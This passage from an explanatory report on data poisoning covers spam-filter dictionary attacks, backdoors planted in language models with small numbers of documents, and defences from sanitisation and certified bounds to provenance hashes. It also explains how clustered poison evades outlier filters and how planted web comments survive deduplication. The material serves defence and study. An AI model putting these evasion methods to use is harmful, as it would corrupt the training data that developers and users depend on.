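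Post-training may also have affected the two behaviours differently. Ordinary conversations train a chatbot to give balanced answers, which works against a strong preference for one brand. Training an agent to run commands makes it better at producing the type of output the attacker wanted, and the clean examples don't contain the trigger. But a trigger is not enough to protect a behaviour, since the gibberish and language-switching backdoors also had triggers and did not survive.

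An experiment could settle much of this by planting both behaviours in the same models, with equally varied documents and the same post-training. Until someone runs it, neither trend is a good basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger.

### General damage and the share of poison

An attacker may simply want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage instead of backdoors. They compared the perplexity of a poisoned model on clean text with that of a matching clean model, and found that the relative increase approximately followed a power law:

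Δ(ε) = (poisoned perplexity ÷ clean perplexity) − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and *a* are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage disappears as the share falls.

A smooth learning problem would normally give an exponent of 2. At the best solution for clean data, the loss is flat, like the bottom of a bowl. A small share ε of poison moves the solution by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that distance. The fitted exponents were generally not whole numbers, so Halder and colleagues looked for a mechanism that could produce other values.

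Their explanation involves data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Suppose a learning method limits each example's influence to a cutoff τ. A higher cutoff keeps more information from extreme clean examples but also gives poison more influence. The best cutoff balances these two effects and depends on ε. The researchers solved this exactly for a simplified regression problem in which the chance of a value above *t* is t^(−q), and found two regimes.

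If there is little clean data for each parameter, a poisoned example may have almost nothing to outweigh it. It does a lot of damage to the few parameters it reaches, and the total is proportional to

τ^(−q) + ετ²

The best choice of τ makes this proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If clean data is plentiful, every parameter receives both kinds, and the clean examples dilute the poison. The damage is then proportional to

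(τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)²

which at best is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share from 1% to 0.01% would therefore reduce the damage 10-fold in the first regime and 100-fold in the second. In a smooth problem it would fall 10,000-fold.

The two regimes resemble the two words in the spam filter, in that dilution works well only where there is plenty of clean evidence on the same point. But the theory concerns general quality, so it can't predict how many documents a backdoor needs.

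Simulations of the regression problem matched both exponents closely. The evidence from language models is weaker. Halder and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data poisoned with either gibberish or text that switched language. The power law fitted approximately, but its exponent changed during training and with model size. To apply the theory to real training, they also have to assume that the training time happens to be of the right order for the amount of poison. The theory plausibly explains why the exponent is not 2, but developers can't yet use it to calculate how much poison a large model would tolerate.

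### Comparison with the 1% of the spam experiments

The dictionary attack's 1% is a share of training messages, while the 0.00016% figure is a share of tokens. The two can't be compared directly, so the table gives both measures. For the language models, the share of documents is a rough estimate that assumes clean documents average 1,000 tokens.

| Attack | Amount of poison | Share of messages or documents | Share of tokens | Result |
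|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary attack, 90,000-word list | 101 emails, 9 million tokens | 1% | About 75% | Filter misclassifies more than a third of legitimate mail |
| Gibberish backdoor, 13 billion parameters | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 0.0001% | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger, before post-training |
| Harmful action, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens | 0.5% | 0.1% | Action on 50.9% or 1.8% of single tries, after post-training |
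| Harmful action, 4 billion parameters, least poison with any success | 2,500 documents, 500,000 tokens | 0.0025% | 0.0005% | Action on 0.07% of single tries, after post-training |

In tokens, the dictionary attack on a filter with 10,000 training emails was more than 20 times as large as the gibberish attack on a 13-billion-parameter model. It also did something much harder, because it affected ordinary mail without a trigger. The attack emails had to outweigh what the filter had learned from thousands of legitimate messages, so the size of the training set mattered. Nelson and colleagues got similar results with 2,000 and 10,000 training messages when the attack emails made up the same percentage of the training set, which meant using more of them for the larger set.

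The two agent results also differ greatly in the effort an attacker would need. By the earlier estimate for web comments, getting 250 documents into a training set would take about 6,400 successful comments. At the same rate, 2,500 documents would take 64,000 comments, and 500,000 documents would take almost 13 million.

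## Sanitisation: finding and removing injected data

A developer who can't keep injected examples out of the intake can try to find and remove them before training, which researchers call sanitisation. The case for it depends on three premises:

- Injected data looks different from clean data, or training on it does harm that shows up in a test.
- The developer can measure that difference or harm without knowing in advance which examples are bad.
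- Removing suspicious examples costs little, even though some of them will be clean.

These premises hold fairly well for the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. They hold less well for attacks with a narrow target, and even less well when the attacker knows how the defence works.

### Testing each email before training on it

Nelson and colleagues' defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests directly whether a new email harms the filter. The defender randomly draws a training set of 20 messages and a separate validation set of 50 from the mail already collected. They train one filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the new email, then count how many validation messages each filter gets wrong. They do this for five random draws and average the difference in errors. If the new email makes the filter clearly worse, they leave it out of the training data.

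The tiny training set makes the test sensitive. Suppose it has ten spam and ten ham messages, and a word appears in one of the ham messages. Under the SpamBayes formula, adding one dictionary email raises that word's score from 0.25 to 0.48, which is in the range the filter ignores. If the training set had 10,000 messages and the word appeared in ten of the ham messages, the same email would raise its score only from 0.05 to 0.13.

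The researchers tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between 4.4 and 6.8 therefore flags every attack email and no ordinary spam.

This is a very good result, but the experiment was small, and Nelson and colleagues call it preliminary. Half the mail was spam, so each validation set had about 25 ham messages. If adding one ordinary spam message to the training set makes the filter misclassify 4.4 more of them, that is over a sixth, which shows how unstable a filter trained on 20 messages is. The experiment also tested only 120 ordinary messages, so the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 2.5% even though there were no false alarms. That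 rate would hardly matter here, because a spam filter works about as well after losing one in forty of its spam examples.

An attacker might stay below the cut-off by splitting the dictionary across many shorter emails, since each email would raise the scores of fewer words. Nelson and colleagues deliberately left this sort of arms race out of their experiments.

RONI could not distinguish the emails of a focused attack from ordinary spam. When a contractor tries to block a rival's bid, the attack harms only one future message, while the validation set contains only past mail. Few of those past messages mention the rival, so a higher spam score for the rival's name barely changes the validation results. A customer who expects bids could add earlier bids from the same companies to the validation set, which might expose the attack, but they would first have to guess which messages somebody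 wants to block. Backdoors are difficult to detect for the same reason, because the validation set is unlikely to contain the trigger.

RONI also needs a filter already trained on clean mail, and enough labelled mail to set some aside for validation, as Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes Spam Filters*. If 1% of the existing mail is dictionary emails, about 18% of the random 20-message training sets will contain at least one. If the share is 10%, about 88% will. Another attack email probably does less additional damage to a filter that has already trained on one, so the test would get weaker as the attack got bigger.

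Computing time is another obstacle. SpamBayes trains by counting, so training it twice for every new email is quick. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) note in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* that this is very slow for most other models.

### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that doesn't remove anything. The dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so spam may still score higher than ham after the attack, even though the default thresholds are now in the wrong places. The dynamic threshold defence recalculates them. The defender trains a filter on half the mail, scores the other half, and computes for each possible threshold *t*

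g(t) = (spam scoring below t) ÷ (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

They set the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, the filter never marked ham as spam, however strong the attack, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as "unsure". But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up 1% of the inbox.

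The likely reason is in the formula. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, the half used for scoring has about 2,500 spam messages. Suppose 100 ham messages still score above a candidate for the upper threshold. For g to reach 0.95, 1,900 spam messages have to score below it, so about three quarters of the spam won't be marked as spam. The user then has to search a large "unsure" pile for real mail, which is much the same nuisance as the attack causes.

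### Separating the attack from ordinary spam

Miller and colleagues wanted a defence that works even if the attack is already in the first training set. They studied a naive Bayes filter, a relative of SpamBayes that describes all spam with one set of word probabilities. Attack emails full of legitimate vocabulary distort that single description, so the researchers allow two:

P(x | spam) = β₁·P₁(x) + β₂·P₂(x)

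Here *x* is the list of word counts in an email. P₁ is meant to describe real spam and P₂ attack emails, and β₁ and β₂ are their shares of the mail labelled as spam.

P₁ starts with the word frequencies of everything labelled spam, including the poison, and P₂ starts with those of the ham, because attack emails resemble ham. The defender then repeatedly calculates how likely it is that each email came from each description, and recalculates both descriptions using those likelihoods as weights. Small differences in word likelihood multiply, so most emails end up firmly in one group. For example, if each word in a 100-word email is on average 1.2 times as likely under P₂, the whole email is about 80 million times as likely. The defender uses a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters to decide whether a second description is worth having. If it is, they discard the group that looks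 more like ham.

The researchers tested this on about 8,000 ham and 8,000 spam messages from the TREC corpus. Their attack emails were as long as ordinary spam, with words drawn at random according to how often they occur in ham. When the attack arrived as a new batch for retraining, the defended filter was about 90% accurate against up to 100,000 attack emails, while an ordinary filter's accuracy fell rapidly beyond 20,000. When the attack was in the original training set, the defended filter did much better than the ordinary one against large attacks and about as well against small ones.

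These attacks used far more emails than the dictionary attack, which ruined SpamBayes with 101. Even 20,000 emails is two and a half times the amount of real spam in the training set. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about small attacks with very long emails.

The method needs no clean spam, which is an advantage over RONI, but it does need clean ham. The second description starts from ham, and the defender compares both groups with ham when deciding which to discard. Spammers who report their own messages as "not spam", as at Gmail, contaminate the ham this defence relies on. Miller and colleagues leave simultaneous attacks on spam and ham for future work. They also note that ordinary spam changes over time, and that a filter might need another description to keep new kinds of spam separate from an attack.

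### Removing outliers

An outlier filter removes training examples that are unusually far from others with the same label. It doesn't require a theory of how spam works, so developers can use it on many kinds of data.

Paudice and colleagues start with a set of trusted examples that somebody has checked, and split it by label. They then score each new example, for instance by its distance from the fifth-nearest trusted example with the same label. The defender sets a cut-off that most trusted examples would pass, such as the 90th percentile of their scores, and removes new examples that score above it. A lower cut-off removes more poisoned examples but also more genuine ones.

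The researchers tested several filters of this kind against optimised poison, which the attacker calculated with full knowledge of the model and its training data. The table gives error rates for a simple linear classifier on two tasks, detecting spam and telling handwritten 7s from 1s. The filter used the fifth-nearest-neighbour score with a cut-off at the 90th percentile.

| Poison added | Spam, no filter | Spam, filter | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter |
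|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 11.7% | 21.0% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 11.7% | 39.1% | 7.9% |

The filter removed most of the harm, and it worsened performance by less than one percentage point when there was no attack. However, the defender had as many trusted examples as untrusted ones, 200 of each for spam and 800 of each for digits. A developer in that position could train on only the trusted examples. The method would be more useful if it worked with a small trusted set and a large untrusted one, which is the situation Paudice and colleagues have in mind.

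Mislabelled examples were much harder to detect than optimised ones. A genuine email with the wrong label has ordinary features and may be close to correctly labelled emails. Label flipping does less damage to an undefended model than optimised poison, but Paudice and colleagues consider it more harmful once a filter is in place.

The result also depends on what the filter measures. In the feature-collision attack, an altered photo of a dog has nearly the same pixels as the original, so a filter that compares pixels would probably accept it. But its features resemble a fish's, so it should stand out among photos of dogs if the filter compares features.

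### Poison inside the allowed region

Optimised poison was easy to catch in these tests because the attackers had maximised only the damage it did. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that outlier filters assume poison is far from clean data, but a better attacker can put it close. The paper cites several attacks that do so.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks designed to evade sanitisation. Each approximately solves the two-level problem of finding the most harmful poison, while requiring every poison example to pass the filter. The attacker also places poison examples close together, so that each has other poison examples as near neighbours and can pass a filter that measures the distance to the nearest neighbours.

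Five common filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on training loss, stopped every earlier attack tested but not the new ones. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam detector trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%.

The malware detector with a single measurement shows how clustering works. Its harmless training files measure 1, 2 and 3, its malicious ones measure 7, 8 and 9, and the attacker wants it to miss a malicious file that measures 6. Suppose a filter removes any file more than 2 away from the average for its label. If the filter uses the true average of the harmless files, which is 2, it removes any injected file that is labelled harmless and measures above 4. An injected file at 4 moves the detector's boundary only to 5.5, so the detector still catches the target.

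But a real filter has to calculate the average from the data it receives. If the attacker adds three files that measure 5.5, the average rises to 3.75. All three poison files are now within 2 of the average, so the filter keeps them and removes the genuine file that measures 1. The boundary moves to 6.25, so the detector misses the target. If the attacker had added only one or two poison files, the filter would have removed them.

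Trusted data prevents this trick. The filter that Paudice and colleagues used measures distances to examples the attacker can't change, so clustering the poisoned examples doesn't help them get past it. The attacker can still look for places near genuine examples where poison would do harm, and there are many such places in text data.

### Putting a limit on the damage

Failed attacks cannot prove that a filter is safe, since somebody may think of a better attack. A year before they published these attacks, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for a guarantee against every possible attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, they consider a defender who removes outliers and then trains on what remains.

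Let *F* be the set of examples that the filter accepts. The attacker can add any examples from F, up to a fraction ε of the number of clean ones. Then the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most

min_θ [ L(θ) + ε · max_F ℓ(θ) ]

L(θ) is the average loss of a model θ on the clean data, and max_F ℓ(θ) is its highest loss on any example the filter would accept.

Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data is no more than its loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Training minimises that combined loss, so no other model θ can have a lower one. The loss of θ on each poison example is at most its loss on the worst example the filter accepts. If the defender can find a single model that does well on clean data and not too badly on anything the filter accepts, they can therefore limit the trained model's clean loss under any attack. For example,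 suppose that model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a worst-case loss of 0.2, and the attacker adds 30% poison. The trained model's average clean loss is then at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. With the hinge loss, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so at most 8% of the clean examples can be misclassified.

The researchers applied this to support vector machines, with a filter that knew the true centre of each class. On image tasks with 30% poison, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 7% for telling digits apart and 10% for telling dogs from fish. The strongest attack they found caused an error rate of only 4%. But on the IMDB reviews, 3% poison increased the error rate from 12% to 23% even with this ideal filter.

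The reviews were much more vulnerable because they contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. This gives an attacker many ways to write a harmful example that is no further from the centre than a genuine review.

In practice, no filter can know the true centres, and a realistic one that calculated them from the poisoned data did much worse. Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee good results for this filter on the image tasks with up to 5% poison. With 30%, their attack raised the error rate from 1% to 40% on digits and from 1% to 22% on dogs and fish.

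The guarantee also rests on two approximations. The loss on new data has to be close to the loss on the training data, and removing clean outliers must not change the model much. The second condition can't be taken for granted, since one of the researchers' example settings removes 30% of the data. The defender also needs clean data to calculate the limit, so the limit is more useful for comparing filters in advance than for protecting a system in use. It doesn't apply to neural networks, whose loss functions lack the necessary shape.

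The guarantee also covers only average error, which can stay within the limit even when the one message or image that matters to the attacker is misclassified. Feature collision, for instance, made a model misclassify one chosen photo with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee for each individual prediction without trying to find the poisoned data. It divides the training data into *k* separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. A fixed calculation on each example's content assigns it to a part, so adding other examples can't move it. An injected example therefore reaches only one classifier and can change only one vote.

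Suppose a company divides its mail among 50 spam filters, and 35 of them classify a legitimate email as ham and 15 as spam. At worst, each injected email turns one ham vote into a spam vote, which reduces the lead of 20 by two. After nine injected emails, ham still wins by at least 26 to 24. After ten there could be a tie, so the result depends on which label wins ties. In general, the number of injected or deleted examples that the prediction can withstand is

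⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − tie) ÷ 2⌋

where *tie* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not, and the brackets mean rounding down. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because it is the same as deleting one example and adding another.

This holds whatever the injected emails contain, so it covers the focused attack, which RONI missed, and poison that looks normal. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023), it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would have no effect on a model trained without poison.

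The drawback is that each classifier learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect using three image datasets. The last column gives the number of changes at which half the test images are still classified correctly and guaranteed to stay that way.

| Images | Training examples | Classifiers | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
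| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The method works well on digits because they are easy to learn from a few examples. CIFAR-10, which contains photos of animals and vehicles, is harder. On this dataset, going from 50 classifiers to 250 made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse, because the individual classifiers became so poor that their votes were spread over many labels.

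Defending only against wrong labels sacrifices much less accuracy. If the developer trusts the images, every classifier can learn general features from all of them and needs only the labels in its own part. With 250 classifiers, this version was 90.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 and withstood 124 changed labels. It would suit a developer who collects the images but pays a contractor to label them.

To guarantee that a dictionary attack of 101 emails cannot change the result, the defence needs at least 202 filters, even when their vote is unanimous. Dividing a training set of 10,000 messages among them would leave each filter with only about 50. The attacker would have to vary the emails slightly, because identical copies all go to the same filter, but that is easy.

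Training many classifiers can take less time than training one large model if each classifier is made smaller in proportion to its share of the data. Wang and Feizi tested this approach on about 1.3 million small images. Training 16 classifiers took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, though classifying new images took about six to eight times as long. However, a vote among 16 classifiers can tolerate at most eight changes to the 1.3 million training images, which is very few.

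Splitting and voting may be close to the best possible defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate roughly in proportion to N ÷ n poisoned ones. If a filter needs 100 messages to work well, a set of 10,000 could tolerate on the order of 100 attack emails. The paper proves this only in certain cases. If the conjecture is true in general, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of optimal, as long as the individual classifiers learn as efficiently as possible.

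The method doesn't transfer easily to language models. A guarantee against the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor would need at least 500 models. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among that many models would leave each with fewer than 12 billion. The models would also have to vote on every token of an answer instead of choosing between two labels.

### Filters for web text

Developers of language models already remove a lot of text from their pretraining data, mainly to improve quality. The second premise is hard to meet at this scale because nobody can train a language model twice for each document. The third is easier to meet because web text is so plentiful that developers can discard many clean pages.

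Deduplication removes repeated text. For *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a small language model, this step removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because several of its sources came from the same Common Crawl pages. Deduplication would also remove copies of a poisoned page if they were similar enough. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, counts two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive words).

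A planted comment falls far short of that. If someone posts the same 50-word comment on two pages of 1,000 words each, the pages share 31 of their 981 runs, or about 3%. This fits the experiment by Graf and colleagues, in which a document-level deduplication filter did not change how many planted comments survived. The 250 gibberish documents would probably survive too, because each combined different ordinary text with different random tokens, and they shared only the trigger.

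Exact matching works well when a developer knows what to look for. The developers of MobileLLM-R2 wanted to keep test questions out of the training data, so they removed every document that shared a run of 13 words or tokens with any of their benchmarks. This removed only 0.4% of the tokens. A developer searching for poison can't use exact matching in this way because they don't have the poisoned text to compare against.

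Quality classifiers can catch poison that reads badly. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes computed text that the owner of a dataset could plant in it to prove later that somebody had trained on the dataset. A standard quality classifier rated all of these texts as low quality. But quality classifiers can also reject a lot of ordinary text. In the comment experiment, the quality filter removed more than half of the pages that reached it, and in a real crawl nearly all of those would have been ordinary pages. A developer who only wants good prose may accept that, but the false-positive rate is very high for a poison detector. Quality filtering also doesn't catch fluent poison, such as a well-written brand comparison or code with a hidden mistake.

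Part of the data selection process for MobileLLM-R2 resembles RONI. The developers used small proxy models, instead of retraining, to estimate each sample's effect on the abilities they wanted the model to have, and selected data based on those estimates. This should remove text that weakens those abilities. Like RONI, though, it can miss a backdoor document, because such a document may not affect any of them.

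False positives matter more when poison is rare. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. A detector that caught all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones would flag 13 million clean documents. The developer could delete them all with little loss, but could not pay people to read them. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one clean document in 10,000 would raise more than 100 false alarms for each poisoned document. Automatic deletion is therefore much more practical than investigation, but the developer would not learn whether there had been an attack.

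### Screening fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are small enough to check more closely, and in most experiments poisoned data makes up a larger share of them. Even so, screening has performed poorly in recent tests.

A common check measures each example's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text, and treats high values as suspicious. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports a test of this check on biased answers of the kind a dishonest supplier might include in instruction data. The biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the clean ones. A filter that removed the text with the highest perplexity would have removed clean answers first, because a language model had written the biased answers and they read very smoothly.

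Anomaly detectors did little better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). The researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean mathematics examples, then tried three detectors designed for text, as well as a language model that judged the quality of each example. They set the cut-off to flag 2% of the data, about the true share of poison, which a real defender would not know. Most set-ups caught no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of the poison that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If it flagged about 100 examples, roughly 38 were poisoned and more than 60 were clean.

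Another approach is to monitor training itself. Earlier researchers had suggested that a model learns ordinary examples faster than poisoned ones, so examples whose loss is still high after some training are suspect. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 training examples, 1% of which were poisoned to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse certain requests. Removing the half with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison and about half of the clean data, which is no better than removing examples at random. The filter failed against this attack because a model learns to refuse more easily than it learns to write a full answer.

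A developer can also rewrite the data instead of filtering it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested this defence, among others, by having a language model rephrase every answer in the training set. The study focused on six defences that act on the data and tried five more against some of the attacks. In some conditions, the defender knew both how the attack worked and what it was meant to teach the model. The paper concludes that poisoning can survive defences that act on the data. The study also included a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Without this control, a filter can appear to work simply because it makes the dataset smaller.

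Some poisoned data contains almost nothing a filter can detect. The lists of numbers in the homeopathic learning experiment, for example, had no visible effect until the researchers added clean data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) also showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

If screening fails, the developer can still look for signs of poisoning in the finished model. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* distinguishes defences that examine a model's parameters before release from ones that examine its internal activity while it runs. Neither kind relies on recognising bad examples, which helps when every example looks normal. But a positive result doesn't identify the documents responsible, so the developer would still have to find them before training a clean replacement.

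## Provenance: knowing where data came from and whether it changed

Sanitisation involves checking training data for its content or its effect on a model. Provenance is a record of the data's history: where it came from, who handled it and whether it has changed. Developers want to use this record to answer three questions, which need different tools.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this the same data as before? | A cryptographic hash, or a stored copy to compare with |
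| Who supplied or changed it? | A digital signature, a log of changes, or content credentials |
| Is the supplier honest? | No record can show this, though a record can help with testing a supplier's data or tracing harm back to it |

Even a perfect record would not stop the dictionary attack, because nobody alters the emails after the attacker sends them.

### Checking that data has not changed

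A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, which Carlini and colleagues recommended to dataset maintainers, produces 64 characters. The code for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3, so capitalising one letter is enough to produce a very different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

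Publishing a hash of each picture in a dataset is a good defence against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures that the dataset links to. The maintainer calculates each picture's hash when adding it to the dataset and publishes the hash beside the web address. A developer who later downloads the picture calculates the hash again and discards the file if the two hashes differ.

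The check also discards pictures that somebody has merely cropped, resized or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of captioned pictures, using an original copy from 2018. Of its 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original. A developer who insisted on matching hashes would therefore lose 62% of the available pictures, most of them almost certainly because of harmless changes. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match a given hash.

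Published hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, included hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

Someone who edits a hosted dataset with a stolen write token can also replace a hash stored beside it, so users need a copy of the hash from another source. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, point out that an attacker might break into a server after the developer has screened the data for poison but before training starts. Recording hashes of the screened data on a separate system, and checking them when training begins, would reveal any change made in between.

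### Signatures, logs and content credentials

A dataset's owner can sign it by using a private key to create a digital signature from the dataset's hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody edits the data, the check fails, and they can't make a valid new signature without the private key. Stokes, England and Kane (2021) proposed using cryptography in this way to prevent poisoning, instead of trying to recognise bad examples, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*.

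Signatures could have limited the danger from the 14 sets of credentials that OpenAI's agents found on Hugging Face. If a dataset's owner stored the private key elsewhere, someone who used the credentials to edit the dataset could not have signed the new version as the owner. But if a platform automatically signs whatever an account uploads, the signature shows only that somebody used the account.

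A lineage log records each step in the data's history, such as a crawler saving a page, a program extracting its text and a filter accepting it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to rewrite all the later ones to keep the hashes consistent, and someone who saved the latest hash before the change can still detect it.

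Such a log makes it much easier to remove poisoned data, though it doesn't stop the data from getting in. A developer who finds one bad document can look up everything else that came from the same website, supplier or account. Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails so that a company can identify malicious users after an attack and exclude them or reduce their privileges.

Content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach signed information to a picture or other media file. They can record who made the file and how it was edited. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other US and allied agencies, recommends them but notes that they can't show whether content is true. If an artist altered a picture with Nightshade and then signed it, the credential would still correctly name the artist.

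### Changing when a snapshot happens

A hash does not protect against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a Wikipedia page just before the snapshot program copies it. The official snapshot already contains the edit, so it matches its hash. Carlini and colleagues suggested changing the timing instead.

If the program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer predict when it would reach a given page. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a bad edit would be in place for about a tenth of the 24 hours. The researchers calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, as long as the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts. The remaining 10.5% is higher than their 6.5% estimate for the attack on the existing system, but that estimate was deliberately low, so random order would probably still help.

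They also suggested holding each snapshot back while volunteers review it. Of the edits that volunteers eventually reverse, about half are gone within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would leave only 10% of them in the snapshot. During the wait, Wikipedia would have to accept changes to the snapshot only from trusted moderators, because attackers could otherwise remove good text from it.

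Both measures work less well for articles with little activity and for languages with few moderators. They also offer little protection against edits that look reasonable to a human reader.

### Which attacks would these records stop?

Applying these tools to the known routes gives mixed results.

| Attack | Would a record stop it? |
|---|---|
| Replacing pictures on a lapsed domain | Yes, if the maintainer recorded the hashes before the change and developers check them |
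| Editing a hosted dataset with a stolen token | Yes, if users have an earlier hash, or the owner signs with a key that the attacker lacks |
| Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot | Not hashes or signatures, but a delay would often work |
| Commenting on somebody else's web page | No, because the crawler first sees the page with the comment on it |
| Selling poisoned examples or labels | No, but a log can identify the supplier afterwards |
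| Publishing a model with a backdoor | No, because the publisher can sign it |
| Sending dictionary emails | No, because the server receives exactly what the attacker wrote |
| Filing false "not spam" reports | No, but a record of who filed them lets the company limit each account |

Hashes and signatures work in the first two cases because a clean version existed before the attacker changed anything. In the other cases, the poison was already there when somebody made the record. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their defences assume an honest maintainer and a clean original list. They also note that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with, a serious gap because many language models train on it.

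### Testing each source's data together

A record of who supplied the data can still help a developer find poisoned data. RONI tests whether a single new email makes a spam filter worse, but one email often has too little effect to measure. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that groups the training data by source and tests each group as a whole. A source could be a sensor, a user account or all the devices with the same firmware version.

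The SpamBayes formula shows why grouping emails by account helps. In the earlier example, 101 dictionary emails raised a rare word's score from 0.05 to 0.905. If they all came from one account, removing that account's mail would bring the score back down to 0.05. Removing only one of the emails would lower it to 0.904, a change too small for any test to detect, which is why RONI needs tiny training sets.

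For each source, the developer trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that source. If the second model does better on a set of trusted examples, the developer removes the source. This takes one comparison per source, so it needs far less training than testing each example separately.

The researchers also describe a version for developers with no trusted data. It divides each source's data into a training half and an evaluation half. When it tests a source, it leaves that source out of the evaluation as well as the training, so that an attacker can't influence how their own data is judged.

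Poisoned examples left in the evaluation set can hide the benefit of removing them from the training data. In a small simulation, the correct boundary between two classes was at 0. Poison from one source moved the model's boundary to 2.84, and training without that source moved it back to −0.20. But the source's examples were still in the evaluation set, with wrong labels that matched the poisoned model's predictions, so measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% when the poison was removed from training. When those examples were also removed from the evaluation set, accuracy rose to 93%.

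The main experiments used the version with trusted data, and each simulated device sent either only honest examples or only poison. In one experiment with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the attack reduced accuracy by about 20%. Grouping by device restored almost all of the lost accuracy when there were 280 trusted examples, but was no better than doing nothing when there were fewer than 120. An improved version of RONI did poorly even with more trusted data.

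A second experiment varied the share of dishonest devices. These are the accuracies when each device supplied 50 examples.

| Dishonest devices | No defence | Improved RONI | Grouping by device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

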